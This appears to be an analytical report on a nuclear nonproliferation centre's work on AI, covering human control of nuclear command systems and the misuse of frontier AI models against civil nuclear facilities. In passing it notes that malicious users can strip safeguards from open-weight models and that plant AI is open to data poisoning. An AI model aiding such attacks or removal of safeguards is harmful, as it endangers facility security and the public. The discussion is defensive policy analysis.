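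The panel did not present the American position. ELN had not commissioned a survey of American writing, and Saltini used her own research for the report's section on the United States. She found that the US government wanted automation to give leaders more time, improve early warning, send orders faster and help find and track targets, while keeping a human in the loop. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the project. The report's warnings apply equally to American systems, but an outside speaker in Vienna could usefully have presented its American section.

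Su and Fayet both wanted the P5 to discuss AI in NC3. Su pointed out that states have no benchmark for how much AI is acceptable or which developments a rival would regard as escalatory. Shakirov proposed a P5 glossary of AI terms, and the experts in Geneva made a similar proposal nine months later. A glossary is probably the easiest step, because it doesn't limit anyone's weapons and the five states have written one before. It would still be contentious, since Russia told the UN in December 2024 that international agreements should not use terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them.

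### Why agreement on human control settles little

All four panellists said that the P5 regard fully automated NC3 as inconceivable, but that states interpret "human in the loop" differently. The published commitments support this. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which covers the period up to July 2026.

| State | Main commitment | What it covers |
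|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 report to the Review Conference | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 2022 defence AI strategy; 2022 paper with France and the United States | Political control of nuclear weapons at all times; all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use |
| France | The same 2022 paper, cited again in 2026 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
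| China | 2024 statement with the United States; 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons; ultimate human responsibility and control of relevant weapon systems |
| Russia | 2026 report to the Review Conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with no stage of the process specified |

The three Western governments use the word "informing", so their promise covers the warnings and assessments that reach a leader, but the Chinese-American statement covers only the decision. A state could comply with the Chinese-American statement while automating the detection of an attack, the judgement that it is real and the choice of response, then asking the president to approve a single recommendation.

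Even the broader promise sets no minimum time for a person to think, and it does not require that they see evidence that has not passed through the same software. Nor does it clearly distinguish between approving an action and being able to stop one, which the Arms Control Association describes as having a human "on the loop". In a crisis lasting minutes, an officer's hesitation could stop an action that needs approval but allow one that goes ahead unless the officer intervenes.

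Saltini notes that there is also no simple way to verify any of these promises. She adds that AI in systems outside NC3, such as intelligence platforms and conventional forces, can affect nuclear decisions too. A government could keep every promise in the table and still act on a false assessment produced by AI in one of those systems.

### The case against a moratorium

A moratorium would be even harder to verify. Saltini hopes that a pause would start a discussion of verification, but proposes no method in the report. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model is a set of files inside a classified system, and its owner could replace it the day after an inspection. Nuclear powers are unlikely to let a rival examine the system closely, because the rival might learn something that would help disable it.

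The unwritten moratorium on nuclear tests shows how much difference this makes. The CTBTO's stations can pick up signals from most nuclear explosions, though they may miss a very small or muffled one, while an AI model running in a command bunker gives off no such signal. Even with this monitoring, states still disagree about compliance. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States accused China at the conference of having conducted a prohibited test in 2020. On 21 May the United States, Britain and France called for a better ability to detect tests of any yield.

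States could carry out more limited checks. Saltini's report suggests that the P5 describe how they manage AI risks in their reports to NPT meetings. Countryman proposes that all five review their safeguards against accidental nuclear war using a common procedure and publish the results. The five states could also show one another which steps people carry out between a warning and a launch order. These measures would build some confidence in a state's procedures, but they could not prove that a forbidden AI model was absent.

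A pause might also delay the improvements in early warning that Austin Long advocates. Its scope is another problem. All five governments already reject autonomous retaliation, so banning it would change little. Banning software that suggests courses of action would matter much more, but the governments find that use attractive. Saltini's own survey cites official French papers that list the evaluation of courses of action among AI's military benefits.

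The best argument for a moratorium is that the five states fear falling behind one another, which could push each to install systems it does not trust. A joint pause would ease that pressure, but only if each state believed the others were complying. For now, a shared declaration with regular reporting seems more achievable than a moratorium, and it would be easier to extend later.

### AI at the Center's diplomatic workshops

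The Center can also discuss these subjects privately with diplomats at its annual workshop. In June 2024, three months after the panel, 55 ambassadors, officials and experts met in Krems, Austria. Two sessions dealt with AI, according to VCDNP's *Multilateral Nuclear Diplomacy in Turbulent Times* (2024). Speakers said AI could shorten the time for decisions and make operators less willing to intervene, because they would feel less responsible for the outcome. They also said it could make safeguards monitoring of nuclear facilities more accurate. Participants worried that poorer countries would have little say over the rules, with 2.6 billion people still offline and most AI developers in the Global North. They also discussed how to verify and enforce limits on military AI.

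The June 2025 workshop had 45 participants and took place days after attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. VCDNP's *Revitalising the Vienna Spirit* (2025) does not mention AI, and the only new technology it names is small modular reactors. In March 2026, more than 60 people heard a briefing on AI in Vienna. They discussed AI's uses in nuclear energy and its benefits and risks for nuclear security and verification, according to VCDNP's *Multilateral Diplomacy and Nuclear Governance in an Era of Rapid Global Change* (2026). That publication does not mention NC3.

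These summaries are short and may omit subjects that came up, but the emphasis moved from weapons towards civil facilities, as it did in the Center's research. There is a diplomatic argument for this shift. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expects talk of AI in nuclear command to meet resistance at NPT meetings and suggests beginning with AI's benefits for IAEA safeguards. An IAEA ambassador can also do more about safeguards than about another country's launch procedures. However, diplomats may get used to discussing AI without discussing its use in nuclear command, which is the most dangerous.

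### What governments have agreed and refused

Governments have found it easier to repeat the principle of human control than to build on it. The United States included it in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it that November. American officials told Saltini they removed it to attract more signatories, some of whom feared that any wording on nuclear use would make the weapons seem legitimate. China took part in the September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul but did not sign its blueprint. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed a narrower version of the principle.

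On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in NC3, with broad support, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). The 2026 Review Conference, which included all five nuclear-weapon states, was a chance to go further. An early draft of its outcome document called for human control "at all times" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. The next draft, dated 21 May, dropped both and referred only to discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026).

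The conference ended the next day, the third in a row to close without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball attribute the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme; AI was not the cause. They also report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. In 2022 Russia alone had blocked agreement, but this time there were divisions across the P5, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

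The five do not agree on what to discuss next either. The United States proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. On 21 May, Britain and France joined it in urging all five to take part. China's representative had already said his country had "no interest" in what he saw as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the state with the largest arsenal. The UK government's *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace* reaffirms Britain's support for the American proposal and the P5 process.

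In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The P5 could take up the subject at any of their meetings. The next NPT Review Conference is in 2031.

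## The projects of 2025 and 2026 on AI and the security of nuclear facilities

The Center's written research on AI deals mainly with civil nuclear facilities, although its public events on AI have often dealt with nuclear arsenals. Between April 2025 and late 2026 it issued four reports on the security of these facilities, covering the supply chain for nuclear plants, the misuse of advanced AI models, networked devices and the regulation of cybersecurity. It also commissioned six papers from outside experts. In October 2025 Sarah Case Lackner and Zaheed Kara, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short introduction to AI models, the first in a series of technology briefs. The main exception to the focus on civil facilities in the Center's list of AI publications is a January 2026 paper by Natasha Bajema and Mara Zarka on how AI may change the spread of weapons of mass destruction over the next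 ten years.

### Why access to material matters most

A terrorist group probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon, but Case Lackner and Kara (2025) accept in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that it might build a crude device using public information. The main obstacle is therefore getting the nuclear material, which states keep mostly in heavily guarded facilities. An AI model that explained weapon physics well would not remove this obstacle, but one that helped a thief defeat a facility's security might.

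Experts worry most about what an international convention calls Category I material, which is at least 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or at least 5 kilograms of unirradiated uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. These are legal thresholds for the strictest protection, not estimates of what a bomb requires. The other serious danger is sabotage that releases radiation beyond a facility's perimeter. Each state decides what level of harm counts as unacceptable.

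Concentrating on facilities also makes the research easier. Much of what governments know about weapon design is secret, so few AI developers could discuss it in detail with nuclear experts, but the two groups can discuss guards, computer networks and document handling without going into how a weapon works.

### The project with the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI developers had already studied how their models might help someone make biological weapons, but they had little contact with nuclear security experts. In the second half of 2025 the Center and the Forum consulted experts from both fields and brought them together in virtual meetings in July and October. They asked which AI capabilities would help an attacker most, how the nuclear risk differs from risks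 to other infrastructure, which safeguards would work, and who could apply them.

The project covered only the misuse of general-purpose models, including autonomous agents, to steal Category I material or carry out sabotage with severe consequences. It left out weaknesses in the AI that nuclear plants install for their own use, as well as facilities that hold other highly radioactive materials.

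The experts generally agreed that AI would help an attacker mostly before an attack, in choosing a target and making a plan. Regulators and courts publish a great deal about nuclear facilities. Until recently, the volume of technical detail gave some protection because few people could make sense of it all, but an AI model can process it quickly. The experts expected this to speed up known kinds of attack more than to create new ones. An attacker would probably still need physical access to the most dangerous facilities. Some experts pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so it is uncertain how much the newest models add.

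Nuclear security depends partly on what an attacker does not know. Operators use "defence in depth", a series of independent barriers, and put the strongest ones around the most dangerous material, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026). Information that helps an intruder moderately at each barrier can greatly increase the chance of getting past them all, because the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three barriers. The chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If better information raised each chance to three in ten, the combined chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 27 in a thousand.

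These findings are expert judgements. Neither partner has published a test that compares what people can plan with and without an AI model, so outsiders cannot tell from the published work how large the risk is. The partners may have good reason not to publish one, since the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on this subject could be hazardous and promises careful review before any release.

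On 2 December 2025 the partners held a half-day meeting and then a panel with Kara and speakers from the IAEA, INTERPOL and the Austrian Institute of Technology. They used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025), the panellists said that the nuclear sector publishes notably more than other infrastructure sectors, and that an attack could turn the public against nuclear energy as a whole. They also wanted a common vocabulary for the two professions.

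Case Lackner and Kara concluded in their report that AI developers and nuclear experts need to work out realistic scenarios together, because either group alone would misjudge the other's field. They also concluded that the two groups must share responsibility for reducing the risk, though most of that responsibility will fall on the nuclear side.

They made two recommendations. One is to set up regular, informal and non-attributable meetings between the two communities, which civil society organisations with close links to both could arrange. The Center is such an organisation, so it has an interest in the advice, but there is a real shortage of people who understand both fields. The other is to design security that can adapt as AI changes, instead of relying on a fixed checklist. To do this, states and operators should manage their data more carefully, assess physical and digital weaknesses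 together, strengthen cybersecurity, check suppliers against AI-assisted impersonation, and train staff to recognise more convincing attempts at deception.

### Who should carry the burden

The case for putting most of the burden on the nuclear side depends heavily on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts, but it loses that control once someone else has a copy. A malicious user can then easily disable the model's safeguards, and other developers may never add any. A nuclear operator must therefore prepare for attackers who use models without safeguards.

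Developers also cannot easily test a model for dangerous knowledge about a facility if the facility's weaknesses are classified. The Forum adds that nuclear risk differs from biological risk because the main bottleneck is material, not hazardous knowledge. Good physical protection works regardless of which AI model, if any, an attacker uses, and the Forum suggests that strengthening and stress-testing facilities may deserve more attention than AI capabilities.

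This conclusion also suits AI companies, whose association, the Frontier Model Forum, funded the workshops. Case Lackner and Kara acknowledge the funding and describe their report as independent research. Its biography of Kara mentions work in the AI industry but does not name the Forum. VCDNP's account of the December event, at which Elena Sokova highlighted the report, lists him as "AI Safety Manager, Frontier Model Forum". It is unclear whether he held that post while writing the report. If he did, the report should have said so, because readers would want to know that one of its two authors worked for the funder.

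The argument from open-weight models is incomplete, though none of this makes it wrong. Developers choose whether to publish a model's parameters, and they can test the model first. Case Lackner and Kara do not discuss whether some models should remain closed, or who should pay when a company's release raises a regulator's costs. Safeguards on closed models can also help even if open ones exist, because they may force an attacker to use a weaker model. The evidence supports the prediction that nuclear operators will do most of the work, but it does not show that AI companies ought to do less.

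The Forum is less definite than the Center on this point. Its update describes "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures are necessary and which industry is best placed to take them. It lists steps developers could take, such as removing some information from models or using software that flags suspicious requests. The Center's work for another funder, Canada, also emphasizes controls at facilities, which suggests that the Forum's money did not produce the conclusion. The evidence is weak, though, because Case Lackner led both projects and wrote mainly for readers in the nuclear field.

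### Suppliers, counterfeits and training data

Global Affairs Canada has funded a separate series called "Nuclear Security in a Changing World". Its current contribution began in November 2025, after the first two workshops, so it presumably paid for those under an earlier arrangement.

The series opened with a workshop for 23 experts at the Center's offices on 14 and 15 January 2025. According to VCDNP's *Workshop on the Nexus of Nuclear Security, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they came from national regulators, industry, universities, research institutes and international organisations. They discussed the supply chain, the network of companies that provides a plant with everything from concrete and pumps to software.

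Counterfeit parts were a problem in the nuclear supply chain long before modern AI. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) cites a 1990 US government study which found that over 60 percent of operating US nuclear plants had, or suspected they had, counterfeit or non-conforming parts. The figure is old, and a non-conforming part may just be badly made, but it shows that unsuitable parts can get through a plant's checks. The paper also cites the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, after someone had reportedly hidden explosives in them before delivery.

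AI could make false certificates and suppliers more convincing. AI models are also a new kind of product to check. An inspector can measure a bolt or test a pump, but an AI model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from, and its calculations are hard to interpret. A plant that buys a model therefore also has to trust the suppliers of the model's training data. Case Lackner and Zarka add that plants may pass sensitive or export-controlled data through AI systems even if they use AI only for office work.

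They recommend that governments and regulators take AI into account in their rules and threat assessments, that organisations train their staff, that security specialists use AI to detect forgeries and map weak points, and that research continue. This advice is sensible but so general that a regulator could plausibly claim to have followed all of it without changing any inspections.

The Center published three commissioned papers alongside the report, also with Canadian funding. According to VCDNP's *Expert Papers* (2025), one, by Christopher Hobbs and Zoha Naser of King's College London, includes case studies of counterfeiting, and another, by Anita Nilsson, a former head of nuclear security at the IAEA, recommends 12 actions to adapt international law and practice. The third, by the cybersecurity consultant Donald Dudenhoeffer, surveys AI in the nuclear sector. It covers reactor design,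 defect detection, predictive maintenance and disaster response, as well as the attitudes of industry, academics and regulators. Dudenhoeffer stresses that plants would need considerable effort and investment to use AI, especially to protect data and connect their equipment.

Some proposals for AI in nuclear plants date from the 1980s, but many became practical only recently. Adoption has been quick since Dudenhoeffer wrote. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all 94 American reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. One new product, a virtual assistant for the industry, launched in August 2026. This quick adoption makes the Center's questions about suppliers more pressing, although an assistant for staff is very different from software that controls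 a reactor.

### Sensors and devices on the network

For its next workshop, on 15 and 16 October 2025, the Center invited 20 technical experts to discuss the "internet of things", physical devices that collect and exchange data over a network. Dudenhoeffer and Lobna Ben Khelifa wrote background papers, as did Khalil El-Khatib with Pooria Madani. On the second day national regulators joined, some of them online, to comment on the draft conclusions, according to VCDNP's *Nuclear Security in a Changing World* (2025). This was a useful check on the advice, much of which regulators would have to apply.

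A vibration sensor on a pump in a nuclear plant might send its readings over a network to a computer. AI software could compare them with earlier readings and advise an operator, through a dashboard, to replace a part before it fails. The same approach could improve the monitoring of a perimeter fence. But every connected device could give an attacker a way into the network, and the AI is vulnerable to data poisoning and misleading inputs.

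Case Lackner and Zarka (2026), in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, conclude that anyone weighing the costs and benefits of these technologies must include the cost of securing them. They expect old plants to have more trouble than new ones, whose designers can build security in from the start. But new plants take so long to build that their digital equipment may be out of date when they open. They also want operators to examine safety, security and computer systems together, keep control of their data, and study how staff behave when they work with AI. They consider human approval essential, but it may be an imperfect protection when events move fast, as it may be in nuclear command.

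Staff or visitors can also accidentally bring in ordinary consumer goods that now contain network connections, sometimes without a clear label. The authors accept that plant operators cannot eliminate this risk and call for better detection and strict rules on personal devices.

Their most important recommendation is to put reliability and resilience ahead of trying to stop every attack, which is unrealistic. They define reliability as arranging a plant so that digital systems cannot affect its fundamental safety functions. A hacker who falsified the pump's readings could then cause confusion or an expensive shutdown, but could not stop the reactor's emergency cooling. Resilience means returning quickly to safe, stable operation after an incident. This advice is more specific than the supply-chain report's, and inspectors could check whether a plant follows it by asking which safety functions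 depend on which computers.

The other recommendations are to include security in every cost-benefit assessment, learn from industries that have adopted these technologies faster, and keep practical guidance up to date. Learning from other industries could help nuclear operators avoid mistakes those industries have already made, but it has limits because few other businesses face comparable consequences if a safety system fails.

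### Cybersecurity and insiders in 2026

Regulation was the main theme of the Center's work in 2026. At an IAEA conference on computer security in May, Case Lackner moderated a discussion with specialists from the United States, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and the IAEA. According to VCDNP (2026), they discussed new AI models that are good at finding software flaws, and the difficulty of verifying a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Zarka presented a paper there and noted that defenders can also use AI, for example to analyse network traffic and detect malicious software.

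The Center then held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity on 24 and 25 June. Participants worried that regulators were falling behind AI developers and that nuclear security staff were falling behind their adversaries, according to VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They discussed how a regulator could give operators useful guidance without writing detailed rules for AI. Rules tied to one kind of model may soon be obsolete, but operators may have too little to act on if the rules name no technology.

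Canada probably funded this workshop, since the workshop was part of the series Canada had supported and took place within the period of its current contribution.

At a Canadian Nuclear Society conference in late October, the Center previewed a forthcoming report on regulating AI and cybersecurity. This was presumably *Outpacing the AI Cyber Threat*, which the Center has since launched. According to the Center, that report examines how regulation of the nuclear sector can adapt to rapidly evolving cyber threats that use AI.

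On 15 October 2026 the Center also held a virtual workshop on how interactions between people and AI affect insider risk, the danger posed by people with authorised access. The workshop identified possible directions for further research.

### How the advice compares with official warnings

The British government's National Risk Register, published in July 2026, lists insider threats and AI-enhanced cyberattacks among the dangers to civil nuclear plants, as Pashby (2026) reports in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*. That November, the National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. It also expected Russia and China to use AI routinely in cyberattacks, according to Milmo (2026) in *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used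 to hack UK infrastructure*.

These warnings support the Center's decision to work on cybersecurity, but they describe a different danger from the one in the Forum project. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers and demand money. Such an attack could disrupt a nuclear operator's offices without affecting its nuclear material or safety systems. It is much more likely than theft or sabotage with severe consequences, and far less harmful. The Center's advice on resilience fits this threat best, because an operator that can recover quickly has less reason to pay.

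In October 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator called the sector safe and secure but judged the maturity of its cybersecurity to be below the expected level, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). An operator below that level would probably gain more from reaching it than from new measures aimed at AI. Much of the Center's advice, such as handling data carefully and designing systems with security in mind, is good practice against any attacker.

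The Center also asks how much nuclear operators and regulators should publish, a question that goes beyond ordinary cybersecurity. Case Lackner and Kara want states to discuss the balance between security and transparency, but do not say where that balance should lie. Removing documents from public websites would not affect copies that people have already downloaded or that developers have used to train models. Removal would also make it harder for local residents to examine a plant's safety.
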